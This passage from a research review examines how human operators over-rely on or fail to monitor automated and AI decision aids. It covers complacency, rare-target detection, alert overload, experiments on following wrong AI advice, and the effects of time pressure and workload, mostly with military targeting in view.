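Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, tried to explain all these errors by attention. In their account, a system's reliability and consistency combine with the operator's own attitudes to make the operator inclined to leave it alone. When other tasks compete for attention, the operator turns to them. Usually nothing bad happens, which strengthens the habit until the operator notices a failure and starts checking again. Some operators never look at the raw data, while others look straight at it without taking it in. The same lapses explain why people follow wrong advice, since an analyst who has not taken in the photograph has no reason to doubt the label. Parasuraman and Manzey found these errors in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure the complacency.

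Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had objected in 2000 that most such experiments do not demonstrate complacency. A person with several things to watch must divide their time, and it makes sense to look rarely at something that rarely goes wrong. Even someone who divides their time perfectly will miss faults that come and go between looks. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Moray and Inagaki add, in a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*, that calling an operator complacent may blame them for poor system design.

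In the 1993 experiment, the better software left two faults uncorrected in every ten minutes, and each lasted up to ten seconds. The gauges therefore needed a human for at most 20 seconds in 600, and a glance at a random moment had about one chance in 30 of finding a fault. With the worse software, the chance was about one in nine. If a glance is enough to spot a fault, glancing at the better software's gauges is worthwhile only when a missed fault does at least 30 times as much harm as a moment's inattention to the joystick. A participant who looked at the gauges every 30 seconds would have caught a third of the faults, the same share as the constant group. The experimenters never said how much harm a missed fault did, so nobody can say whether looking that often was enough.

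The odds are far worse for a machine that fails once in an eight-hour shift. If the fault lasts ten seconds, a random glance has a 1 in 2,880 chance of catching it. To be sure of seeing it, the operator would have to look every ten seconds, or 2,880 times in the shift.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a similar flight simulation, and found that the best pattern of looking was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This can happen when misses are serious enough to make looking worthwhile at every level of reliability, because the right interval then depends on how long a fault stays visible. Their results don't clearly favour either side. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided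 their attention less efficiently than the model recommended, so they were not ideal samplers. But they became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so.

Explanations based on complacency can also be circular. Dekker's *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) applies an older criticism by John Flach to the 2010 model: an investigator says a crew lost situation awareness because it was complacent, and knows it was complacent because it lost situation awareness. This is a fair criticism of accident reports that infer complacency from the accident. It has less force against an experiment that records where people look, because those records are evidence separate from the miss itself.

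Researchers could settle much of the dispute with an experiment in which participants know the fixed penalties for missing a failure and for taking time from other tasks, and have practised enough to learn how often the machine fails. The researchers could then calculate the best rate of looking and compare it with eye-tracking records. People who looked less often than the best rate, and kept doing so after the penalty for a miss went up, would be complacent. People who looked at the best rate and still missed failures would have an impossible job. If they missed a fault while looking at the right gauge, how often they looked could not explain the miss. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, notes that the best rate is very difficult to define for real supervisory work, so this test may never be possible outside a laboratory.

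Existing studies meet only some of these conditions. In 1997, Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, where they were easier to see, but detection remained poor when the automation's reliability was constant. This suggests that the effort of looking did not fully explain the poor detection. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, engineering students used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft's life support. Each diagnosis had a known set of readings that would confirm it, so the researchers could count the checks people skipped. Participants skipped some checks, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had skipped more than those who did not. Moray could still reply that checking everything is not necessarily the best use of limited time.

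*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were right 70, 85 or 95 per cent of the time. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays. They did not look most at the one that failed most, as good samplers with scarce attention would, or neglect the one that failed least, as complacent operators would. They detected about the same proportion of failures at each level of reliability, and did worse under high workload. They also failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, perhaps because only a false alarm directs the eye to the place that needs checking.

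The dispute matters less to an army that relies on operators to catch a machine's mistakes than it does to psychologists, because both sides predict that people will miss many rare failures of a reliable machine. They disagree about who is to blame and what to change. If operators are already sampling the machine's output sensibly, warning them about complacency will not help, and designers need to make failures last longer or show up more clearly.

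### How much the machine does

A designer who wants operators to stay attentive might give the machine less to do. The best-known evidence on this choice is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. They ranked systems by *degree of automation*, which rises when a machine handles later stages of the work (choosing a course of action as well as analysing information) or does more within one stage.

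With a higher degree of automation, people performed better as long as the machine worked. Their workload also tended to fall, though less clearly. When the machine failed, they performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effects of failure were worst when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the launcher example, this is the difference between software that marks vehicles on a map and software that recommends which one to strike. Operators who see only the marks still have to work out a plan, so they know the situation when a mark turns out to be wrong.

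More automation can still reduce errors overall. Suppose it prevents one human error in every 100 routine cases but causes 20 more in every 100 cases where the machine fails. If all errors are equally serious, it reduces the total as long as the machine fails in fewer than about one case in 21. Even then, its buyers should not count on the operator as a safeguard, because operators make more errors than before when the machine fails.

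Most of the 18 experiments used simplified simulations, so the finding may not carry over to experienced crews. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator and reported in 2020 that the predicted trade-offs did not appear. Professionals who know a plant well may keep track of it whatever the automation does. A nuclear crew also has an advantage over a targeting cell facing a new enemy, because the physics of its plant stays the same.

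### Rare targets in baggage

Security screeners have a shorter task than radar operators because they judge each bag separately, in a few seconds. They also rarely find a threat. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the effect of this rarity in 2005 by asking volunteers to find tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, roughly like those in an X-ray of a bag. Volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The tools were equally easy to see in all three conditions.

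People who rarely find anything answer "nothing there" sooner. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that many of the misses were slips from habitually pressing the same key. In 2007 they let participants correct their last answer, and most of the effect of rarity on misses disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year with a harder baggage search that also allowed corrections, and the effect persisted. Slips probably explain many of the misses in easy searches but far fewer in searches as difficult as checking a packed suitcase.

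In the harder searches, the criterion changes most. *The vigilance decrement* describes a similar finding by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun in 1969. Their participants looked for an oversized disc in rows of six, and both correct reports and false alarms became more common as the share of rows with a target rose from 2 to 36 per cent.

According to the formula for the optimal criterion, this shift is the correct response to rare threats if all errors are equally bad. It is undesirable at an airport, where missing a bomb is much worse than opening a harmless bag. People learn how rare threats are from every bag they see, but they know how serious a miss is only because someone told them.

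Professional training does not remove the effect. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners during their final evaluation. In the first three blocks, at most 5 per cent of the simulated bags held a threat and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags held a threat and the screeners got full feedback. They detected a larger share of the threats in that block. When threats became rare again in the fifth, the screeners still did better than in the first three and were more willing to report a threat. Airports insert test images among real bags partly for this reason. The screeners knew they were being evaluated, and threats at a real checkpoint are far rarer than 5 per cent, so misses could be more frequent at work than in the study, although experienced screeners might do better than new ones.

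Adding a detection aid splits this job in two, because threats are fairly common among the images it flags and extremely rare among the rest. In the earlier example, only one in 932 objects that drew no alert was hostile. An operator who checks the unflagged images for missed threats is looking for very rare targets, which is the kind of search people do worst. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites clinical evidence from Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is particularly pronounced in ambiguous or low-prevalence cases, especially under time pressure.

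### Faces on a candidate list

Passport offices use face recognition to catch people who apply under a second identity. The software compares an applicant's photograph with a large database and displays the closest matches. An officer then decides whether any of them shows the applicant. This process closely resembles target nomination.

In 2015, David White and colleagues measured how well people do this, using candidate lists from a system that screened real passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60 per cent of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist examiners with extensive training and experience in comparing faces did better than both groups by about 20 percentage points.

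The software makes the officer's task difficult because it searches a huge database for the faces most like the applicant's, so the wrong candidates are all lookalikes. Telling them apart is much harder than telling random strangers apart. Any good filter leaves the hard cases to the person using it. Software that searches for launchers, for example, discards everything that is obviously a tractor, so the only tractors its operator sees are those that look like launchers.

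In a 2014 study, White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else, and those with many years of service did no better than recruits. Daily practice probably fails to help because officers seldom learn that they were wrong, for example when they have approved a fraudster's passport.

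Fraud is also rare, which should make it harder to detect. In a 2014 experiment by Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger, students missed a much larger share of mismatched pairs when these made up a tenth of the pairs they saw rather than half. White and colleagues estimated that human errors could cut a system's accuracy in use to half of that measured in benchmark tests of the software.

### Alert load in cyber defence

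Unlike Mackworth's watchers, analysts in a security operations centre, which defends an organisation's computer networks, face a constant stream of alerts. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day, about one every 19 seconds. The teams could not deal with 67 per cent of them and considered 83 per cent to be false positives. Vectra sells software marketed as reducing this load, so its figures may be too high. If they are roughly right, about 760 alerts a day are genuine, and a team that chose at random which third to examine would leave about 500 of those unexamined.

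Teams learn which kinds of alert are nearly always harmless and close them unread. Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed analysts for a 2022 study, found that many "false" alarms were technically correct. The software had detected exactly what its rule described, but the cause was a legitimate program or an employee doing their job. Better detection would not remove such alerts, because the software lacked the local information needed to tell that the activity was harmless.

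Conklin and colleagues describe how this could develop on a submarine, where one technician watches a network of nearly a thousand devices and also helps run the combat system. The technician can fix some alerts, but others need a dockyard, and some come with the system as installed and never clear. A notice about outdated printer firmware appears in the same list as a warning of a hidden intruder. Eventually the technician stops believing the display, and then stops looking at it. Conklin and colleagues argue that an intrusion would do the most damage when traffic, manoeuvres and shallow water are taking up the most attention. This is a reasoned scenario, not an experiment. Their central claim is that conditions aboard predict how well people review alerts, which they call a hypothesis to test.

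In a 1995 laboratory study, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. Someone who does this without being able to tell true alarms from false ones will catch only about a quarter of the true alarms and still spend effort on false ones. They would do better to answer every alarm or none, depending on how harmful it is to miss a true alarm compared with answering a false one.

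False alarms do not always have this effect on professionals. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 conflict alerts at American air traffic control centres in 2009. Almost half were false, but controllers did not appear to ignore true alerts more often where false ones were more common. Many had dealt with the conflict before the alert came. Controllers can see the aircraft on their radar and judge an alert in a second or two, whereas an analyst may need half an hour to find out why a server contacted an unfamiliar address. How quickly the operator can check an alert may therefore matter as much as the false-alarm rate. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests the same about whether people follow bad advice.

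AI tools now sort and explain these alerts. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, participants triaged alerts with an AI tool in simulated operations centres. Small changes in how the tool phrased its explanations, and in how often it marked an alert as high-confidence, pushed people towards over-reliance or lasting scepticism. The designer who chooses the wording therefore influences the operator's criterion, probably without meaning to.

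Analysts at work seem to rely less on the judgment of such tools. Ronal Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in a live operations centre put to a language model over ten months. They reported in 2025 that the analysts used it mostly to interpret technical data and build context, and rarely asked it for a verdict. But these analysts chose when to consult the model and what to ask. When software has already sorted an analyst's queue, the analyst does not have that choice and may never see the alerts it moved to the bottom.

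## Experiments on advice: when civilians follow a machine that is wrong

Operators at work seldom learn which of a machine's recommendations were wrong, so nobody can easily count how often operators follow bad advice. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding in advance when the advice will be wrong. They can then give the same wrong advice to hundreds of people and compare their decisions with those of people who received none. Most participants have been students or paid volunteers, although many of the tasks imitate military ones.

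### Mistakes that people could have caught

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Students flew a simple simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the gauges were always right. Students with the aid responded to about 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to about 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

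The missed events are omission errors, and they resemble the lapses of people who watch a reliable machine. The commission errors are more surprising, because the aid's prompt drew attention to a problem that one look at the gauges would have disproved. The experiment does not show whether students failed to look, or looked and still deferred to the aid. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of such errors, calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. An army could reduce the weak kind by making contrary evidence harder to miss, but that would do little for an operator who has seen the evidence and still follows the machine's advice.

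In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, set seven short puzzles. Each had a tempting wrong answer and included all the information needed to check the advice. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents.

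Some participants could consult a version of ChatGPT beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short rationale. The first study tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the AI solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71 per cent when its answer was right and 32 per cent when its answer was wrong. They opened the chat for about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

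The 80 per cent figure overstates the AI's influence, since many people would have given the tempting answer without help. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm, but it includes puzzles for which people never opened the chat. If the wrong answers harmed only people who read them, they reduced those people's accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Access to the AI also made people more confident (an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it), although about half its answers were wrong.

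Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from the answers, and someone who checks but misses the error gives the same wrong answer as someone who never checks.

In the second study, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone did one puzzle without the AI as a baseline. The table compares that baseline with the results of the 315 people who used the chat at least twice.

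| Puzzles solved | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without AI | 47% | 33% |
| Frequent users, AI right | 80% | 71% |
| Frequent users, AI wrong | 20% | 12% |

People under a time limit did much better with a correct AI than people with neither a limit nor an AI, but with a faulty AI they solved only about one puzzle in eight. People opened the chat for 50 per cent of the puzzles with the limit and 54 per cent without it, and there was no reliable sign that hurry made them worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Part of the fall in accuracy may be due to the scoring, because Shaw and Nave counted unanswered puzzles as wrong.

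A third study, with 450 people, tested whether motivation would help. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20 per cent in the other group, but they still accepted more than half. The study cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the feedback, which may have taught people that the AI made mistakes. A targeting cell could offer rewards more easily than it could give feedback after every decision.

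### Advice that nobody could check

Sometimes an operator can check a recommendation only against memory or a first impression. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put volunteers in this position on a simulated drone mission. The volunteers saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its assessment, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

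The robot introduced itself as fallible, but it did not analyse anything. It disagreed with the volunteer in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of who was right. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with students facing a life-sized robot or a projection of it, and then online with a broader group of American adults.

| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
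| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identifications correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online group did worse than if they had tossed a coin. Random advice can have this effect because the volunteers' first answers were mostly right, so the robot was mostly wrong when it contradicted them. Volunteers almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed, so their loss of accuracy over the whole mission was only about half the loss shown in the table.

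The online volunteers thought the robot was more capable than they were, rating its ability 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own 2.9. Given that belief, following the robot was reasonable. When two observers judge independently and disagree, it makes sense to side with the one who is right more often, so a volunteer who is right 72 per cent of the time and believes that the robot is right 90 per cent of the time should give way in every disagreement. The volunteers' mistake was to assume the robot was better when they had almost no evidence for it.

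The volunteers had little chance to correct their view of the robot's accuracy, because they never learned which answers were right and the robot always agreed with them in the practice round. An alert volunteer might have noticed that it disagreed too often. A robot with 90 per cent accuracy would contradict a person with 72 per cent accuracy in about four rounds of 12, and this one did so in six. But few people could draw a firm conclusion from a difference of two rounds.

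Volunteers did not defer blindly. In the student experiment, those who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it. In both experiments, people were less willing to change their answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally. Holbrook and colleagues therefore suggest that bad advice might more easily persuade people to hold fire than to kill. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect. People reversed 65 per cent of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed by text and 68 per cent when the robot had a face and gestures.

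### What people believe about the adviser

Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison, so their volunteers might have deferred to anyone who sounded competent. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested human and machine advice on the same task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, Japan, South Korea, Russia, France, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city residents.

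Respondents used a set of identifying features to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds with clear pictures, feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds that followed, some or all of the features were hidden and respondents had either ten or seven seconds to answer.

After each answer, the software randomly assigned the respondent to one of nine conditions. In eight, an adviser offered an identification and the respondent could change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and was either right or wrong. In the ninth, the respondent got no advice and the first answer stood.

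Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Since right and wrong advice were equally common, the adviser must have contradicted the first answer in about half of those rounds. Respondents therefore changed their answers in at most about 46 per cent of disagreements, less often than the drone volunteers did. They had no general preference for machines. A fully tested human swayed them more often than a fully tested algorithm, but an algorithm still in testing swayed them more often than a human still in testing.

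Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how experience of AI affects these choices. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be averse to it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate their grasp of a subject. To test this, they combined each respondent's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and score on two quiz questions into an index from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent and then fell to 16 per cent at the top.

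The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. The model's published coefficients reproduce the 16 per cent only for a perfect score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 they give about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background in AI. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so the right-hand side of the curve is based on relatively few people.

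The curve also doesn't show whether people were right to follow the advice, because it only measures how often they switched. Better evidence comes from respondents who had done badly in the practice rounds. When they changed an answer after AI advice, the new answer was better about half the time among those with little background in AI and nearly 70 per cent of the time among those with a lot. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people judge when to take its advice. However, the figure would also be higher if the more knowledgeable respondents had made more mistakes in their first answers, because there would have been more for the advice to correct.

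People who were better at the task were less influenced by advice. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. The average respondent identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, little better than guessing between two answers, so most had little reason to trust their own judgement over any adviser's.

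People also revise their beliefs about a machine after seeing it fail. In three experiments published in 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed students photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave a verdict on each photograph. The students at first expected the aid to perform well, but after seeing its mistakes they distrusted even reliable versions. Students who were told why the aid might err, for example because shading in the landscape can resemble a human form, trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this trust was unwarranted.

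The explanation probably worked by changing how students interpreted the aid's mistakes. When the aid reports a soldier on a plainly empty hillside, a student who doesn't know why may conclude that it is broken and could fail on any photograph. A student who knows about the shading can attribute the mistake to that limited cause and keep trusting the aid on other photographs. In Lee and See's terms, this student has information about the aid's process as well as its performance.

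But the explanation covered only the cause of the errors, not their frequency. The same explanation about shading could be true of an aid that is wrong on one photograph in twenty or on one in three, and it makes the errors of both seem more excusable. Students' trust would be better calibrated if they used the explanation to doubt the aid on photographs with heavy shadow and trust it on clear ones. If they take it as a general reassurance, it raises their trust in good and bad aids alike. An operator would learn more from knowing how often the aid errs in shadow and how often in open ground.

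Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations of AI advice may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their decisions.

### Facts or a recommendation

An aid can be wrong about a fact or about what to do. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman compared these two kinds of error in 2007 with a simulated "sensor-to-shooter" task, in which 18 participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One aid only organised the information, such as the distances between units. Three others also advised on the decision, by ranking all possible pairings, listing the best few or recommending one. The researchers set the aids to be right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

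Participants decided faster with a reliable aid than with no aid. When the aids were right 80 per cent of the time, errors by the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than errors by the information aid. At 60 per cent reliability, errors by both kinds of aid reduced accuracy.

At 80 per cent reliability, even the aid that ranked every pairing caused the larger drop in performance, so leaving the alternatives on the screen was not enough to make people weigh them. This matters for software that ranks sixty possible launchers, because its designers might assume that a full list preserves the operator's judgment. With only eighteen participants, the study could not estimate the size of the effect precisely, but its direction fits the lumberjack effect in the later meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues.

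### How general the pattern is

Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 experimental studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total, nearly half of them from Horowitz and Kahn's survey. Eleven of the studies concerned health care and five national security, while others covered finance, public administration and hiring. Over-reliance appeared in most of these fields, including among professionals doing the kind of work they normally do.

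In one study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For highly experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These comparisons may exaggerate the harm done by wrong advice, because correct advice may have raised the first figure above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. They still show that experience considerably reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not eliminate it.

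Three studies in the review found no automation bias. Their participants followed advice selectively, mostly when it agreed with what they already believed. In a Dutch experiment by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, participants who saw low scores from an algorithm were more willing to end a teacher's contract if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. For the same reason, an approver might accept a faulty nomination of a building they already suspect and reject an equally faulty one of a building they believe harmless, a pattern that a total error count would not show.

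Romeo and Conti's review cannot show whether over-reliance is more common than aversion, the rejection of good advice, because it included only studies that focused on over-reliance. They searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance". Their sample does show that over-reliance occurs in many settings. A single group can show signs of both over-reliance and aversion. In a 2021 study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, yet still relied on it.

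Bad advice may also affect people's decisions after the machine is gone. In an experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers classified images in a simulated medical task, first with help from a biased AI and then without it. Once unassisted, they made the AI's characteristic error no less often than before, and extended it to ambiguous images. If operators learn the same way, those who take over from a faulty system would not immediately judge independently, because they would have picked up some of its faults.

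### What untrained volunteers can show

These experiments are better at identifying causes than at predicting error rates. Shaw and Nave randomly chose which AI answers were wrong, so they can be confident that the wrong answers caused the extra mistakes. But the 80 per cent rate at which people solving puzzles followed wrong recommendations is not a reliable estimate for operators, because it depends on how tempting the wrong answer is, how hard it is to check and how often the machine is wrong.

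The machine's error rate differs greatly between the laboratory and the field. In the three recent experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time or carried no information. No army would knowingly keep such a system. People using a system that is right 95 per cent of the time have much better reason to follow it, and they might be less prepared for its rare mistakes. The recent experiments could therefore understate how often operators would follow a wrong recommendation, while overstating the total number of errors.

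Low stakes probably make volunteers less careful. Holbrook and colleagues tried to counter this by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. Participants said they took the task seriously, and their reluctance to change an identification from ally to enemy supports this, but they knew that nobody would die. In Shaw and Nave's third study, payments and feedback doubled the rejection of wrong answers, which gives a rough idea of how much difference effort can make. However, a 20-cent reward is very different from responsibility for a death, and fear of making a mistake could as easily lead someone to follow the machine as to check it.

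Volunteers may also assume that researchers would not give them a useless aid, which would make them more trusting than they are outside the experiment. Soldiers have a similar reason for trust, because their own army has tested the system and ordered them to use it.

The participants' lack of training is the more serious limitation. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable substitute for junior personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ in identifying aircraft. Their results cast some doubt on this, since people who did well during practice were harder to sway, and military instruction is meant to make people better at such tasks. Kahn and colleagues have since given the task to West Point cadets, who were less susceptible to automation bias than the public.

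## Experiments on stress: time pressure, workload, fatigue and threat

Most of the volunteers in the advice experiments were rested, safe and doing one thing at a time, but operators at war may be none of these. People call the resulting difficulties "stress", a word that covers at least four conditions. *Time pressure* means having less time than the job normally takes. *Workload* can be high with or without a deadline. *Sleep loss* reduces the operator's capacity to do the job, even when there is little to do. *Threat* is the prospect of harm, such as a missile strike or public humiliation.

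War often combines time pressure, heavy workload, fatigue and threat, but each can occur alone. A drone pilot in Nevada at four in the morning may be exhausted but in no danger. A rested air-defence crew may be watching only one aircraft and have good reason to fear it. The distinction matters in practice because adding a second analyst would halve the workload but not reduce fear.

### How stress might affect checking

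In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal narrows the range of cues people use. They drop the least relevant cues first, so moderate arousal can improve performance by removing distractions. As arousal rises further, they start to lose cues they need.

The predicted effect of this narrowing on an operator depends on which cues are central. If the software has drawn a bright box round a supposed launcher, a frightened operator will probably keep looking at the box and miss the old date in the corner of the photograph. That operator will follow wrong advice more often. If the operator is absorbed in the photograph and the advice appears in a side panel, the same narrowing will make them miss good advice.

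Robert Hockey argued in 1997 that people under strain protect their most important goal by working harder, and as a result neglect side tasks, take shortcuts or tire themselves out. Their main results can look normal until a new demand arrives that they have no capacity left to meet. If he is right, operators who regard checking as their main job will keep checking and neglect other tasks, while those who think their job is to clear the queue will drop the checks first. A commander who counts only approvals will not see that the checks have been dropped.

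Peter Hancock and Joel Warm argued in 1989 that both too little and too much demand impair performance. In their model, people adapt to a wide range of demand, so performance stays fairly level in the middle and drops steeply towards either extreme. Too little demand is also a strain, because it takes effort to keep watching a screen where nothing happens. If the model is right, an officer might check nominations about as well at thirty an hour as at ten, but much worse at forty, and the first increase would give little warning of the drop. Automating some of the work would help an overloaded officer but could worsen the performance of a bored one.

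A short deadline can prevent checking without any of these mechanisms. If finding a newer photograph takes 40 seconds and the operator has 20, even a calm operator can't finish.

### Less time to decide

Stephen Rice and David Keller tested time pressure in 2009 by having people look for targets with a diagnostic aid. According to the summary in *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, people in a hurry complied with the aid more than people with plenty of time. This helped when the aid was highly reliable. Hurried people did as well as the aid alone or better, while unhurried people tended to ignore its advice and did worse than it would have done alone.

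*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) also varied the aid's reliability in a simulated drone search. Time pressure again made people depend on the aid more. Overall performance rose when the aid was highly reliable and fell when it was less reliable.

In a hypothetical case, an operator is right 85 per cent of the time, an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the operator sides with the aid in half of their disagreements, the final decision is right 90 per cent of the time. If time pressure raises that share to nine-tenths and changes nothing else, the final decision is right 94 per cent of the time. With an aid that is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same change lowers accuracy from about 73 to 63 per cent.

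Time pressure makes the operator less useful as a safeguard, even with the good aid. The aid makes five errors in every 100 cases. The operator who sides with it half the time corrects about two of them, while the hurried operator corrects fewer than one. Overall accuracy still rises under the deadline, so an army that measured only accuracy would conclude that the deadline had improved oversight.

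Other experiments found no benefit from time pressure. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect a luggage X-ray. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, time pressure harmed performance whether or not people had an aid. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure harmed only the people working alone. In both experiments, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid by itself.

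The difficulty of the search may explain the conflict with Rice and Keller's results. A later experiment in their line of research suggested that time pressure helps only when the target is hard to find. If a target is nearly invisible, looking longer may mainly give people unjustified confidence that nothing is there, so they overrule an aid that is right. But people lose useful evidence when they are rushed through a search in which a careful look would reveal the target, such as a weapon in a bag. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2024) found that people in a simulated medical search searched less when they were hurried and also when they had an aid.

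In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used a task closer to approving a machine's plan. Participants accepted or rejected a recommendation about the best uncrewed vehicle to send on each mission. With 12 seconds instead of 25, they used the advice less accurately, detected fewer of its errors and reported a higher workload. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit also reduced accuracy, but people had to solve those puzzles from scratch, so some of that loss probably came from their own unfinished reasoning.

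### Too much work, and too little

*Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), a US Air Force master's thesis, tested workload in a simulated command task. The experiment appears to be the one behind a 2004 article by David Biros, Mark Daly and Gregg Gunsch on deception. Forty graduate students and officer cadets directed fighters from a simulated radar aircraft. Software recommended where to send each fighter. Participants could accept a recommendation with one click or give the order manually, which took at least three clicks.

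Half of the 40 participants read in a briefing that an information attack had temporarily disabled the system and that its recommendations might now be unreliable. Within each half, half the participants had a heavy workload, with about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy aircraft to handle as the other half. This made four groups of ten.

| | Trust afterwards (scale of 1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
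|---|---|---|
| Light load, no warning | 4.7 | 82% |
| Heavy load, no warning | 4.9 | 84% |
| Light load, warning | 3.5 | 42% |
| Heavy load, warning | 3.4 | 62% |

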